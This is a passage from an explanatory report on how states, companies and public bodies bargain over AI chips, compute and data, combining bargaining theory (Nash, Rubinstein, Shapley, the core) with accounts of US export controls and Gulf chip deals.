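# Multi-party negotiation over shared AI resources: how states, companies and public bodies with unequal leverage make and break deals on compute and data

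## What are the parties bargaining over, and what would each have without a deal?

States, companies and public bodies bargain over who may use the chips, data centres, electricity and data that artificial intelligence needs, and on what terms. Developers train a modern AI system by having thousands of specialised chips process a very large body of data until the system can write text, recognise images or operate software. Each later use of the system also takes computing power. Researchers call the chips, data centres and electricity "compute".

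Firms in many countries supply these inputs. *The AI Supply Chain* (Gambacorta and Shreeti) divides the industry into five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure (computers rented over the internet), training data, foundation models (large general-purpose systems on which others build) and applications. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides it more finely, into 14 layers and 137 elements, and traces how 47 countries and territories take part. Firms from the United States and China appear in most or all of the layers, while many countries in South America, Africa, Southeast Asia, the Gulf and Eastern Europe have firms in only one or two. Even the United States cannot build the world's AI infrastructure alone, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Almost every party therefore needs something from another, but some need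 it far more.

### What changes hands

Some deals are for chips. The buyer pays the supplier, who may also need an export licence, which is a government's permission to ship the chips abroad. Other deals are for time on a cluster, a set of chips wired together to work as one machine, which a customer can rent from another country without owning any hardware. *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a ChinaTalk newsletter article of November 2026, put rented foreign clusters at roughly a fifth of China's compute. A party may also want to use a finished model, either through the developer's servers or as a file to download and run. Some deals are for datasets, such as newspaper archives, medical records or recordings of a language that few websites use.

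A party can accept money instead of AI resources. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Clare, Manning and Dennis, lists three things that rich AI states and companies could share: the resources for building AI, access to finished systems, and profits. A country that receives only profits can spend them as it likes, but it gains no ability to build AI and little say over those who do. A country that accepts subsidised access to a foreign system may come to depend on it, and the provider's government can later use that dependence as leverage.

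Chips and data also differ as goods. While one company runs a training job on a chip, nobody else can use that chip, and a supplier can refuse to deliver it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) names four properties that make compute easier to control than the other inputs to AI: large clusters are hard to hide, outsiders can measure their capacity, suppliers can exclude a user, and a handful of firms dominate key steps of production. Data, algorithms and trained models lack these properties. Copying a dataset leaves the original intact, and a holder who has handed over a copy has no practical way to get it back, even if the contract requires its return.

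Copying a dataset costs almost nothing, but cleaning, documenting and hosting it, and defending its licence, take ongoing labour and money (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*). Whether a developer can withdraw access to a model depends on how it delivers the model. It can cut off a customer who uses the model through its servers, but a downloaded model stays with whoever has the file.

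Chips lose their commercial usefulness within three to six years, so a buyer who has secured one shipment will soon have to negotiate again. Until recently, a government that licensed chips for export lost most of its control over them once they arrived. A US rule of November 2026 changes that. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that rents more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. ChinaTalk equates the threshold with about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a very small cluster. A foreign data centre that later starts renting these companies computing power above the threshold must also get permission for the chips it has already installed.

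### Who holds what

The United States has most of the compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in *Geopolitics of AI* (updated October 2026) that 72 per cent of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips that China makes for itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues count clusters by location and find a similar split for 2025, with about three-quarters in the United States, 14 per cent in China and less than 5 per cent in the European Union. Both sets of figures are estimates because owners do not publish full inventories.

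Private companies own most AI compute. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. A foreign government that wants American computing power may therefore have to negotiate with both the company that sells it and the US government that licenses the sale, and their interests may differ.

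There are fewer suppliers further up the chain. The American chip designer Nvidia accounts for over 60 per cent of total compute, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most advanced machines for making chips come from Japan, the Netherlands and the United States. China is trying to build a separate chain, but Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, its leading chip company, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

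Other states offer a place to build, and their main selling point is speed, because chips cost much the same everywhere and a finished data centre earns nothing without a power connection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large project takes about 22 months to go from approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom and 42 in Germany. The Emirati figure predates the war with Iran, during which Iranian strikes hit data centres in the Emirates and Bahrain. The Gulf's capacity is also limited, since its states together generated a little over 800 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, against 4,300 in the United States and 9,500 in China. Southeast Asia has also become a major destination for chips. Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia all rank among the world's eight largest importers relative to the size of their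 economies, the former US National Security Council official Chris McGuire said in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand*.

Minerals give China a strong position of its own. It produces 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some chips, according to *Gallium* (Schnebele, 2026), published by the US Geological Survey. China banned gallium exports to the United States in December 2024 and suspended the ban for one year in November 2025.

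There seems to be no comparable tally for data. Governments regard data as an asset. Liu and Turobov found that national and specialised datasets were among the four elements that AI policies mention most. But the holders are scattered across publishers, hospitals, online platforms, statistical offices and language communities. A count would also mean less than it does for chips, because several parties can hold the same data at once.

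Some states have little AI compute of any kind. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list Australia, Italy and South Korea as having no major publicly known AI cluster in operation. South Korea still has something to bargain with, because it hosts some of the world's most advanced chip factories. A country's place in the supply chain also depends on whether one counts its companies or its territory. Liu and Turobov link companies with headquarters in Switzerland to nine positions in the supply chain, only one of which involves activity on Swiss soil. Vietnam's territory hosts four positions, while its own firms hold one. Neither a headquarters nor a factory by itself gives the local government control, but the government can at least tax and inspect a factory on its territory.

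### The vocabulary of a bargain

Economists call the parties' total gain from a deal, compared with having none, the "surplus". Suppose that a technology company wants to build a 100-megawatt data centre in the Emirates and would otherwise build it in Texas. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, in a financial model whose conclusions they call tentative, value such a site in the United States at roughly $10 billion over its life and give the Emirates an advantage of about 3.5 per cent. The surplus is then about $350 million plus whatever the Emirates gain from having the site.

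The "disagreement point" is what each party gets while there is no deal. As long as the company and the Emirati authorities are negotiating, the plot stands empty and the company delays revenue that would reach nearly $200 million a month at full capacity.

An "outside option" is what a party can get by leaving the table for good and dealing elsewhere. Here, the company can build in Texas, which limits what the host can demand. If the host asks for a local partner, cheap computing time for its own ministries and higher taxes, and these together cost the company more than $350 million, the company does better to leave. In the same model, a one-year delay costs the American site about $550 million, which would raise the most the Emirates could extract to around $900 million. A short war in the Gulf would put the Emirati site 1.7 per cent behind the American one, and the host would then have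 to pay the company to come.

A coalition is any group of parties that could make a deal without the rest. France and the Emirates, for example, are pursuing a joint data-centre venture worth more than $30 billion that does not need the United States as a partner. Liu (2026) argues in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* that middle powers gain influence by combining complementary strengths. By contrast, Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that blocs without the United States will lack the scale to compete and that American technology remains indispensable. The dispute is largely about outside options, which differ from one good to another. A country that dislikes the terms for an American model can turn to a Chinese one, and Bresnick (2026) describes how Chinese models are spreading in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.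 As the title indicates, though, these models often run on American hardware, and the alternatives to that hardware are much more limited.

"Leverage" is whatever lets a party obtain better terms, such as a good alternative, patience, a veto or something the others cannot replace. China's large share of the gallium market gives it leverage over buyers who cannot easily get the metal elsewhere, but market share alone can overstate that leverage. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that European gallium prices in 2026 were around five times the Chinese domestic price. Yet Schnebele estimates that American imports of gallium metal more than doubled in 2025, at a price only about 30 per cent higher, even though China's export ban was in force until November. The United States consumes only about 19 tonnes a year out of a world output of about 900, and a buyer that needs so little can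 probably get it through third countries.

Even parties with almost nothing to offer would have some access to AI without a deal. Clare and colleagues note that users in more than 150 countries have downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times, and that prices for access to advanced systems are falling fast. A small state that gets no special deal can use what the market supplies, but it has no assurance that the terms will last. A foreign provider can raise the price of a hosted system or withdraw it in a crisis, and nobody can stockpile access. Such a state may want a deal less to obtain AI than to secure reliable terms for using it.

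### Three kinds of talks

Parties negotiating over AI resources are often dividing something scarce. Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026) reports that demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, so chips that go to one buyer do not go to another. The parties bargain over shares, and leverage decides much of the outcome.

In other cases, the parties contribute to a shared pool. Garrido-Merchán's examples include the National AI Research Resource in the United States and Europe's EuroHPC programme, which use public money to give many researchers access to computing capacity. Data cooperatives similarly pool their members' records under common ownership. The difficulty is getting the parties to contribute. Suppose five states could each pay up to $10 million towards a common cluster, and every million spent produces $3 million of benefit, shared equally among them. If all five pay in full, each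 spends $10 million and receives $30 million in benefit. But a state gets back only $600,000 for each million it spends, so each does better by letting the others pay. If they all reason this way, which economists call free-riding, the cluster is never built.

In talks about mutual restraint, the parties agree to hold back, for instance by not training systems above a certain size until they know how to make them safe. As with the shared pool, each party is tempted to carry on while the others hold back, because it would still benefit from their restraint and would also get ahead.

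The temptation is harder to manage for some goods than for others. The operator of a shared cluster can close the account of a member that has not paid, so the five states above could solve much of their problem with a membership rule. An openly published dataset offers no such remedy, because anyone can copy it. Restraint is harder still to manage, because no one can withhold the reduction in danger from a state that refused to sign. But large training runs need large clusters, which others can detect and measure. Sastry and colleagues therefore discuss physically limiting how many chips can be linked together, and requiring several parties to consent to a risky training run.

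A single negotiation can mix these kinds. A Malaysian data centre that wants American chips is competing for a scarce good, but under the November 2026 rule it must also accept a restraint by checking its customers' identities and refusing large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies that lack authorisation. Clare and colleagues describe a friendlier version, in which leading AI states offer access to the technology on condition that recipients adopt common safety standards. Tying restraint to supply makes it easier to enforce than a promise alone, because the supplier can refuse the next shipment of chips to a party that breaks its word.

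## How does leverage turn into a larger share?

Bargaining theorists have several answers, and they disagree most about whether a better offer elsewhere improves the deal at hand, which matters a great deal to weaker parties. In an invented example, a chip holder, H, owns a large stock of AI chips. A site holder, S, has land with a power connection, and a data holder, D, has records that would make a model more useful. H can earn $40 million by renting out its chips for ordinary work. S and D earn nothing alone or as a pair, because neither has chips. H and S can make $80 million together, H and D can make $60 million, and all three can make $120 million. The surplus from a three-way deal is $80 million, which is the $120 million total minus the $40 million H can earn alone.

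H has the most leverage, since nobody makes anything without it. The theories differ on how far above 40 it can get.

### Splitting the gain

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed an answer based on the properties that an agreement between rational parties should have, rather than how they bargain. He proved that only one division has all of these properties. The parties leave nothing undivided. No party accepts less than its disagreement point. Parties in identical positions get identical payoffs. Removing options that the parties did not choose does not change the agreement. The agreement also does not depend on the units in which a party measures its payoff, which economists call scale invariance. Navarro and Veszteg (2020) state these conditions formally and test them in the laboratory in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*.

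The division that meets the conditions maximises the product of the parties' gains over their disagreement points. If two parties would have a and b without a deal, and x and y with one, this division makes (x − a) × (y − b) as large as possible. If they are dividing money and value every dollar equally, their gains add up to a fixed surplus, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when the numbers are equal. Each party therefore gets its disagreement point plus half the surplus. A party can gain 50 cents for every dollar by which it raises its own disagreement point or lowers the other party's.

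The same reasoning works for three parties. Together, H, S and D gain 80, so each gains 26.7. H ends up with 66.7, and S and D with 26.7 each. H takes more than half of the total, but its advantage comes entirely from the 40 it started with.

A weighted version lets one party take more of the gain itself. In the two-party form given in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), the deal maximises the product of one party's gain raised to the power θ and the other's raised to the power 1 − θ. The first party then gets a fraction θ of the surplus. If H had a weight of one half, and S and D a quarter each, H would get 80 and the others 20 each. Some set of weights will fit almost any division after the event, so weights explain a deal only if one can say beforehand where they come from.

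### The price of waiting

Patience is one source of unequal weights. *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (Rubinstein, 1982) models two parties who take turns proposing how to divide a pie of size 1. If one refuses, it makes the next proposal after a delay. Each party has a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that measures what a payoff one round later is worth to it today. A party with a factor of 0.95 loses 5 per cent of its share's value with each round of waiting. Neither party can bind itself to a final offer, so a threat counts only if the party would want to carry it out when the time came.

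The solution follows from two lines of reasoning. Let d1 be the first party's discount factor and x the share it keeps when it proposes. Let d2 and y be the same quantities for the second party.

- The second party can refuse and keep y in the next round, which is worth d2 × y to it now. The first party offers exactly that much and keeps the rest, so x = 1 − d2 × y.
- The same holds with the roles reversed, so y = 1 − d1 × x.

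Substituting the second equation into the first gives x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2). The second party accepts at once because it would get no more by waiting.

If the first proposer has a discount factor of 0.95 and the responder 0.80, the proposer gets 0.83 of the pie. If the impatient party proposes first, the patient one still gets 0.79. If both have 0.95, the proposer gets 0.51. Patience therefore matters far more here than going first, although the right to propose can matter much more in bodies that decide by vote.

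*Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), a survey of this work, shows that the advantage of going first disappears as the time between offers shrinks. Each party's share then equals the rate at which the other party loses value by waiting, divided by the sum of the two parties' rates. With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.80, the more patient party's share settles at about 0.81. This is the weighted Nash solution with θ equal to 0.81, so the parties' relative patience can explain the weights.

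In negotiations over AI resources, one can often guess who loses more by waiting. A company with chips on order and no building to put them in loses revenue every month, while a government with an empty plot may lose little. Chips also age fast, so a company that holds them may be in more of a hurry than its size would suggest.

The exact numbers depend heavily on the assumption that delay costs each party a percentage of what it will get. If delay instead costs each party a fixed sum per round, a first proposer with the lower cost takes everything, however small the difference. If the proposer has the higher cost, it gets only an amount equal to the other party's cost of one round. When the costs are equal, many outcomes are possible, and in some of them the parties waste time before they agree.

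Binmore and colleagues also point out that when a pie divides only into coarse pieces and the parties are very patient, any division can be possible. They consider such cases unusual, but a single site or export licence is hard to divide, so the parties may need to add cash payments to reach the fine divisions that the theory assumes.

### When does a rival offer help?

If a rival supplier offers S 20 for its site and nothing else changes, S is now worth 20 alone, and S and D together are also worth 20.

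If the offer of 20 raises S's disagreement point from 0 to 20, the surplus falls from 80 to 60. The Nash solution splits the surplus equally. Each party gains 20, so H gets 60, S 40 and D 20. S gets 13.3 more than it would without the offer, even though it never accepts it.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, called this a naive way to treat outside options. In their analysis, being able to leave helps a party only if it would actually leave. Economists call this the outside option principle. S gets 26.7 from the three-way deal and would lose 6.7 by leaving for the rival's offer of 20, so H and D can ignore a threat to leave, and the offer doesn't change S's share.

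An offer of 35 would change the result, because S would rather leave than accept 26.7. H and D would have to match the offer but would not need to exceed it, so S would get 35. H and D would divide the remaining 85, and if they shared their gain equally, H would get 62.5 and D 22.5. If 35 had instead been S's payoff at the disagreement point, S would have got 50.

The formal result covers two parties, and the extension to three is only an illustration. The economist Herrero found in 1985 that many outcomes were possible in a model where several players must all accept a division.

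Even when a rival offer improves one party's terms, the other side can keep most of the remaining gain. For the company weighing Texas against the Emirates, a data centre would be worth roughly $350 million more in the Emirates. If the plot earns nothing for anyone during talks and the host has no other gain from the project, an equal division of the whole value would leave the company with little more than half of what Texas offers. Its threat to leave is therefore credible, and the host must match Texas. Once the host has done so, it can hold out for nearly all of the extra $350 million. If Texas were instead the company's disagreement point, each side would get $175 million of that sum. Under the outside option principle, the company's alternative guarantees it the value of the Texas offer but does not give it a share of the remaining gain.

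The right reading depends on how the party comes to receive its alternative. In *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compare two reasons parties want to settle, dislike of waiting and fear that the talks will collapse. In both cases, when the pressure to settle is slight, offers and counteroffers lead close to the Nash solution, provided one picks the right disagreement point.

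If S can rent its site to the rival on short leases while it talks to H, the rent belongs in the disagreement point, because S receives it during the dispute. H's 40 belongs there too, because its chips can do other work until a deal starts. So does the rival's offer if a war, an election or a new export rule might end the talks against everyone's wishes and leave S with the rival. But if S has one power connection and the rival wants an exclusive ten-year lease, S must leave the talks with H and D to take the offer. The 20 is then an outside option and helps S only if it exceeds what S would get by staying in the talks.

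The laboratory evidence is mixed. In Binmore, Shaked and Sutton's experiment, the prediction that unattractive outside options do not matter performed well against the conventional one. Kahn and Murnighan (1993) found less support for the theory in *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, which varied in a single design patience, outside options, the chance that talks would end and who went first. The data largely refuted the exact predictions. Players without an outside option demanded more than predicted, and players with one seemed to expect this. But behaviour shifted in the predicted direction. According to Anbarci and Feltovich, it moved between 48 and 88 per cent as far as predicted, depending on the measure.

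There is also a theoretical objection that the principle treats the outside option as a known amount, whereas S would have to bargain with the rival too. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller with one good and two possible buyers. If the buyers value the good at 100 and 70, the principle predicts that the first buyer gets it for 70, since an even split would give the seller only 50.

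That prediction holds if nobody's behaviour depends on earlier rounds. If behaviour can depend on them, Abreu and Manea show that any price between 50 and 100 is possible among patient players. If everyone expects the seller to keep returning to whichever buyer has just refused, the buyers hardly compete and the price can fall to 50. If the richer buyer instead expects a refusal to send the seller into long, fruitless talks with the other buyer, it may pay nearly 100 to avoid the wait. A holder of scarce chips with two interested states is in much the same position. How much the holder gains from the second state's interest depends partly on whether the first state believes the holder would really switch.

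### What each coalition could do without the others

H and S can make 80 without D, while H and D can make only 60 without S. D therefore adds 40 to what the other two could make, and S adds 60. The equal split ignores this difference, which H would certainly bring up in the talks, and gives S and D the same share.

The Shapley value, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, takes these coalitions into account. If the parties join the deal one at a time, each can be credited with what it adds on arrival. That credit depends on the order in which they join, so a party's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Three parties can join in six orders.

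| Order of joining | H adds | S adds | D adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| H, S, D | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| H, D, S | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| S, H, D | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| S, D, H | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| D, H, S | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| D, S, H | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 76.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

Compared with the equal split, H gets 10 more, D gets 10 less, and S happens to get the same. H gains because it can start something with either partner, while neither of them can start anything without H.

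With the rival's offer, S adds 20 instead of nothing when it joins first, or second after D. H, joining later, then adds 20 less (100 instead of 120 if it joins last). S's average rises to 36.7. D still gets 16.7, so S's gain comes entirely from H's share. Under the equal split, half of S's gain came from H and half from D.

| Rule and treatment of the rival's 20 | H | S | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, no rival | 66.7 | 26.7 | 26.7 |
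| Equal split, rival moves the disagreement point | 60.0 | 40.0 | 20.0 |
| Shapley value, no rival | 76.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Shapley value, rival counts as what S is worth alone | 66.7 | 36.7 | 16.7 |
| Either rule, rival is only an outside option | no change | no change | no change |

The Shapley value suits parties who want a rule for crediting contributions, such as the members of a shared cluster or a data pool, but it does not guarantee that they will stay. The core is the set of divisions that no coalition could improve on by leaving. In the example without a rival, D cannot get more than 40 in the core, since H and S would otherwise have less than the 80 they can make without D. For the same reason, S cannot get more than 60. H must get at least 40. The equal split and the Shapley value both meet these conditions, as do many other divisions. A division that gives H the whole 120 is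 also in the core, because S and D can make nothing without H.

With only two parties, the core narrows the outcome even less. Anbarci and Feltovich explain that it requires only that the two divide everything and that each gets at least its disagreement payoff. In the core, the rival's offer to S works rather like an outside option, ruling out divisions that give S less than 20 and leaving all the rest available.

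The core allows far fewer ways to divide the gains when someone is replaceable. Suppose one site holder faces two identical chip holders, and the site makes 100 with either stock of chips. The second stock adds nothing. The site holder and the first chip holder can make 100 on their own, so they would do better to drop the second if it took any share. The same applies to the first. The site holder therefore takes all 100 in the core, although the Shapley value would give it 66.7 and each chip holder 16.7. This is why a state with a good site wants competing suppliers, and why a chip supplier is much better placed when no other chips will do.

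The core can also be empty. Suppose any two of three similar states can build a cluster worth 100, and all three together can build one worth 120. Each pair would need at least 100 to stay. Adding up the three pairs counts every state twice, so the three states would need at least 150 in all, but they have only 120. Whatever split they agree on, two of them can gain by leaving the third out. Middle-sized states that want to pool compute can run into this problem even when everyone would gain from a joint project. To stay together, they need a binding agreement or some disadvantage to leaving.

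### Alternatives that only one side can see

All of this assumes that everyone knows what everyone else could get elsewhere. Real parties often don't, and they have good reasons to exaggerate.

Suppose the rival has offered S either 20 or 50, and only S knows which. H and D together make S one final offer. If they offer 50, S accepts either way, and they keep 70. If they offer 20, S accepts only if the rival has offered 20. They keep 100 if S accepts, but only the 60 they can make without S if it refuses. The low offer is better for them on average whenever the chance that the rival has offered 20 is above one in four. H and D may therefore reasonably make the low offer, and if the rival has offered 50, S leaves. The parties then make 110 between them when they could have made 120. Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* describes the same trade-off between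 states on the edge of war: a higher offer is more likely to succeed but leaves less for the state that makes it.

If S can make counteroffers, the result may be delay instead of refusal. A party that loses little by waiting can show this by holding out. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008) note in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?* that in many models of crises, either the other state accepts the first offer or war follows. In their own model, a dissatisfied state that is not too impatient can reach a peaceful agreement after several offers and counteroffers. Powell doubts that hidden information explains conflicts that last for years, since the parties learn about each other, and puts more weight on shifts in strength.

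The option to leave a negotiation can even harm the party that has it. Wickelgren (2009), in *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, considers a seller who could break off talks and sell on the open market. This option makes it harder for a buyer who places a low value on the good to use delay in the talks, and it can leave the seller worse off than without it.

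Cooperation can also change a state's alternatives to a deal. *How uncertainty about outside options impedes international cooperation* (Urpelainen, 2012) models two states choosing between a shallow deal and a deep one. The deep deal produces more but requires investments that are hard to reverse. A country makes this kind of investment when it builds its public services around one supplier's chips and models. In the model, some states could cope if the deal collapsed and others could not, but each state knows only whether it could cope itself.

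In an invented example, the shallow deal produces a total of 1 and the deep deal 2. If the deep deal later breaks down, a secure state ends up at −1 and a vulnerable one at −4. Once both have invested, they divide the 2 according to the Nash solution. The secure state gets 2.5 and the vulnerable one −0.5, so the vulnerable state would have done better to refuse the deep deal.

If both knew this beforehand, the secure state could pay the other 0.5 in advance, and both would accept the deep deal. But if nobody can check who is vulnerable, a promise of compensation gives every secure state a reason to claim that it is vulnerable too. The lie saves it from paying a vulnerable partner and earns it a payment from a secure one. Unequal pairs therefore settle for the shallow deal, or reach no deal if one insists on deep cooperation and the other refuses. A larger joint gain does not by itself solve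 the problem, because secure states would still have a reason to lie about being vulnerable.

Urpelainen's result depends on treating the alternatives as disagreement points. If −1 and −4 were only outside options, neither state would want to take them, and each would get half of the 2. The vulnerable state should therefore worry most if the other side can hurt it during the dispute, for example by suspending chip deliveries or access to a hosted model until it agrees to new terms. A contract that kept deliveries and access going during a dispute would remove much of that leverage.

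Urpelainen illustrates the problem with two historical cases. In the free trade talks with the United States that ended in 1988, opponents in Canada feared that the treaty would make their country too dependent to resist later demands. Canada made most of the concessions, consistent with the model's result that the more vulnerable state sometimes makes concessions to the less vulnerable one. Between 1983 and 1985, France and West Germany failed to agree on a joint fighter aircraft, partly because the French feared that the Germans would take the technology and become competitors. Both cases fit the model, but other causes could also explain them, so they do not test it.

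The remedies Urpelainen discusses are limited. A vulnerable state could prove that it is vulnerable by taking some step that is less burdensome for it than for a secure state, but such steps are hard to find. The two states could let an international organisation run the deal, but this works poorly if each state must still carry out the deal at home, or if the stronger one can pressure the organisation. A forum in which states declare their positions helps vulnerable states find one another. But it can also reduce deep cooperation, because some vulnerable states that would otherwise have taken the risk learn that their partner is secure.

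### The pull of equal shares

In the laboratory, people do not use their leverage as fully as the Nash solution predicts, and their agreements cluster around equal shares.

Anbarci and Feltovich had 176 people at the University of Aberdeen bargain in pairs over £10. Each had first earned a disagreement payoff, the money they would get if the pair failed to agree, by turning the letters of words into numbers at 15 pence a word. In theory, an extra pound on a person's own disagreement payoff should raise their share by 50 pence, and an extra pound on their partner's should lower it by 50 pence.

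Among those who agreed, the combined effect was 0.68 when the two people could exchange offers freely for two minutes, but only 0.25 when each had to name a single demand without seeing the other's. People who cannot coordinate seem to fall back on half each because it is the obvious guess. The effect was much stronger when one person's disagreement payoff exceeded half the money, so that an equal split would have given that person less than no deal. It then reached 0.72 with single demands and 0.87 with free offers, the latter statistically indistinguishable from 1. In free bargaining, equal splits made up 42 per cent of agreements when neither person had such an advantage, but only 8 per cent when one did.

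Navarro and Veszteg gave people still more freedom. They recruited 210 people, nearly all students, in Paris and Tokyo and gave each a virtual chicken farm. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 hens and could chat while doing so. The farms differed in how many eggs a hen laid, how much tax the farmer paid and how many hens each person would get if the talks failed. About 86 per cent of pairs agreed, and almost all of those that did divided every hen, as Nash's first condition requires.

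The Nash solution is scale invariant, so the division of the hens should not change merely because one farmer's hens lay twice as many eggs. Participants instead tended to move hens to equalise the money, and equal payoffs were the most common agreement overall. About 15 per cent of agreements left someone with less than their disagreement payoff, the amount they would have received without a deal. This became rare when equal payoffs would have cost that person 62 per cent or more of their disagreement payoff.

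On average, the agreements came closest to a rule called "deal-me-out". Under this rule, the two people get equal payoffs unless that would leave one of them below the no-deal payoff, in which case that person gets exactly the no-deal payoff and the other takes the rest. The outside option principle gives the same division for two equally patient parties. But participants in Paris and Tokyo received their alternative whenever the talks failed, so it was a disagreement payoff, and under the Nash solution it should have shifted the split even when it was small. Participants mostly treated it as a floor. So when outside options seem not to matter in a test, the reason may be that people prefer equal splits as long as each person gets a minimum, rather than that they reasoned carefully about who would really leave.

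Fairness still affects bargaining when the players are unequally patient. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model* gave players different discount factors and found that fairness and learning shaped the outcome alongside rational calculation. In the best-fitting model, players adjusted from the previous agreement and were biased towards refusing unfair offers.

In 64 per cent of the pairs that failed to agree in Paris and Tokyo, the person with the weaker alternative refused to take less than the partner, even when the partner's first offer was better than no deal. A party with strong leverage risks losing the deal if it offers only slightly more than the other side could get alone, although under standard theory the other side should accept.

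Equal payoffs would give H, S and D 40 each. H would get no more than it earns alone, but the division would still lie in the core, so no coalition could do better by leaving. The experiments are too different from this case to predict that H would accept. They involved pairs of strangers bargaining over small sums, who could see exactly what each agreement was worth to both. Navarro and Veszteg note that in earlier experiments the preference for equal payoffs varied with this kind of information. Companies and governments rarely disclose what a supply of chips is worth to them, so a weaker party that asks for an equal share will find it harder to show what that share would be.

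## How has leverage been used in real deals over AI chips?

In a laboratory, the experimenter sets what each person gets if talks fail, but in real deals over AI chips, outsiders have to infer this from what the parties threatened, offered and finally did. The United States has the most leverage. Since January 2025, its government has used it to write caps on chip exports to most of the world, strike separate deals with rich buyers in the Gulf, trade concessions with China and gather a group of partner states.

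### Caps for most of the world

Governments and cloud companies in most countries wanted advanced chips that they could not make themselves. The outgoing Biden administration wanted to stop those chips reaching China and to keep the training of the most capable models in the United States and closely allied countries. It also wanted other governments to align their export controls, clean energy and technology security with its own policies. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, issued what became known as the AI diffusion rule, using access to chips to pursue all of these aims.

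The Biden administration published its terms in advance instead of negotiating with each country. The White House (2025) listed the main limits in a fact sheet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) added limits on where trusted companies could build.

| Buyer | Limit on advanced chips |
|---|---|
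| Buyers in 18 close allies and partners | None |
| Orders of up to about 1,700 chips, outside arms-embargoed countries | No licence needed, and no effect on the country's cap |
| Vetted companies from the United States and close allies | No more than 7 per cent of their chips in any one other country, and at least 75 per cent in the United States and allied countries (US companies had to keep at least 50 per cent at home) |
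| Vetted companies from other countries | 320,000 over two years |
| All other buyers in a country, taken together | 50,000, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with the United States |
| Buyers in countries under a US arms embargo, including China | Refusal in nearly all cases |

Officials would normally approve licences until a country had used up its cap, then refuse them. Their leverage was the threat of refusal and the offer of a doubled cap to governments that signed. In *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good*, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) estimate that a cluster of 320,000 Nvidia H100 chips would have been about twelve months behind the largest clusters by 2027. A company from outside the allied group could therefore have built a large cluster, but it would have stayed roughly a year behind.

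These terms were most restrictive for rich states that wanted very large clusters. A hospital or university could order chips without a licence, and a small state could use its cap without investing in the United States.

The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, and companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, after the change of administration, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. American industry and allied governments had protested, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A May 2026 decision by GAO, which audits the government for Congress, confirmed that the rule was still legally in effect (*U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security*, 2026). It also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress.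 The caps stayed in effect until 19 November 2026, when the Bureau formally removed most of the diffusion rule.

The United States had far more leverage than any country it capped, but it gained very little from trying to use it this way. Officials dropped the caps before companies had to comply, so it is unknown how many governments would have signed an agreement to double their cap. Part of the problem was that two parties with different interests held the leverage. The government could refuse a licence, but Nvidia and the cloud companies would lose the sale, so they had good reason to side with the foreign buyers.

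Officials dropped the rule before its caps could push buyers towards other suppliers, but they were evidently worried about that possibility. At the same time, they warned companies that using certain Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend line, could violate US export controls. Penalties can include imprisonment, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The warning made the main alternative to American chips less attractive to buyers in any country that does business with the United States. Those buyers probably lost little at the time, because Huawei can make far fewer AI chips than Nvidia.

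### Chips for investment in the Gulf

Three days after the announcement, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi, and his administration had begun to sign agreements with Gulf states one by one. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia wanted chips to build their own AI industries, and could offer land, power and very large investment funds. The US government wanted their money, new markets for American companies, and assurance that the chips would not end up serving China. Its threat was to withhold the licences that any large shipment needed.

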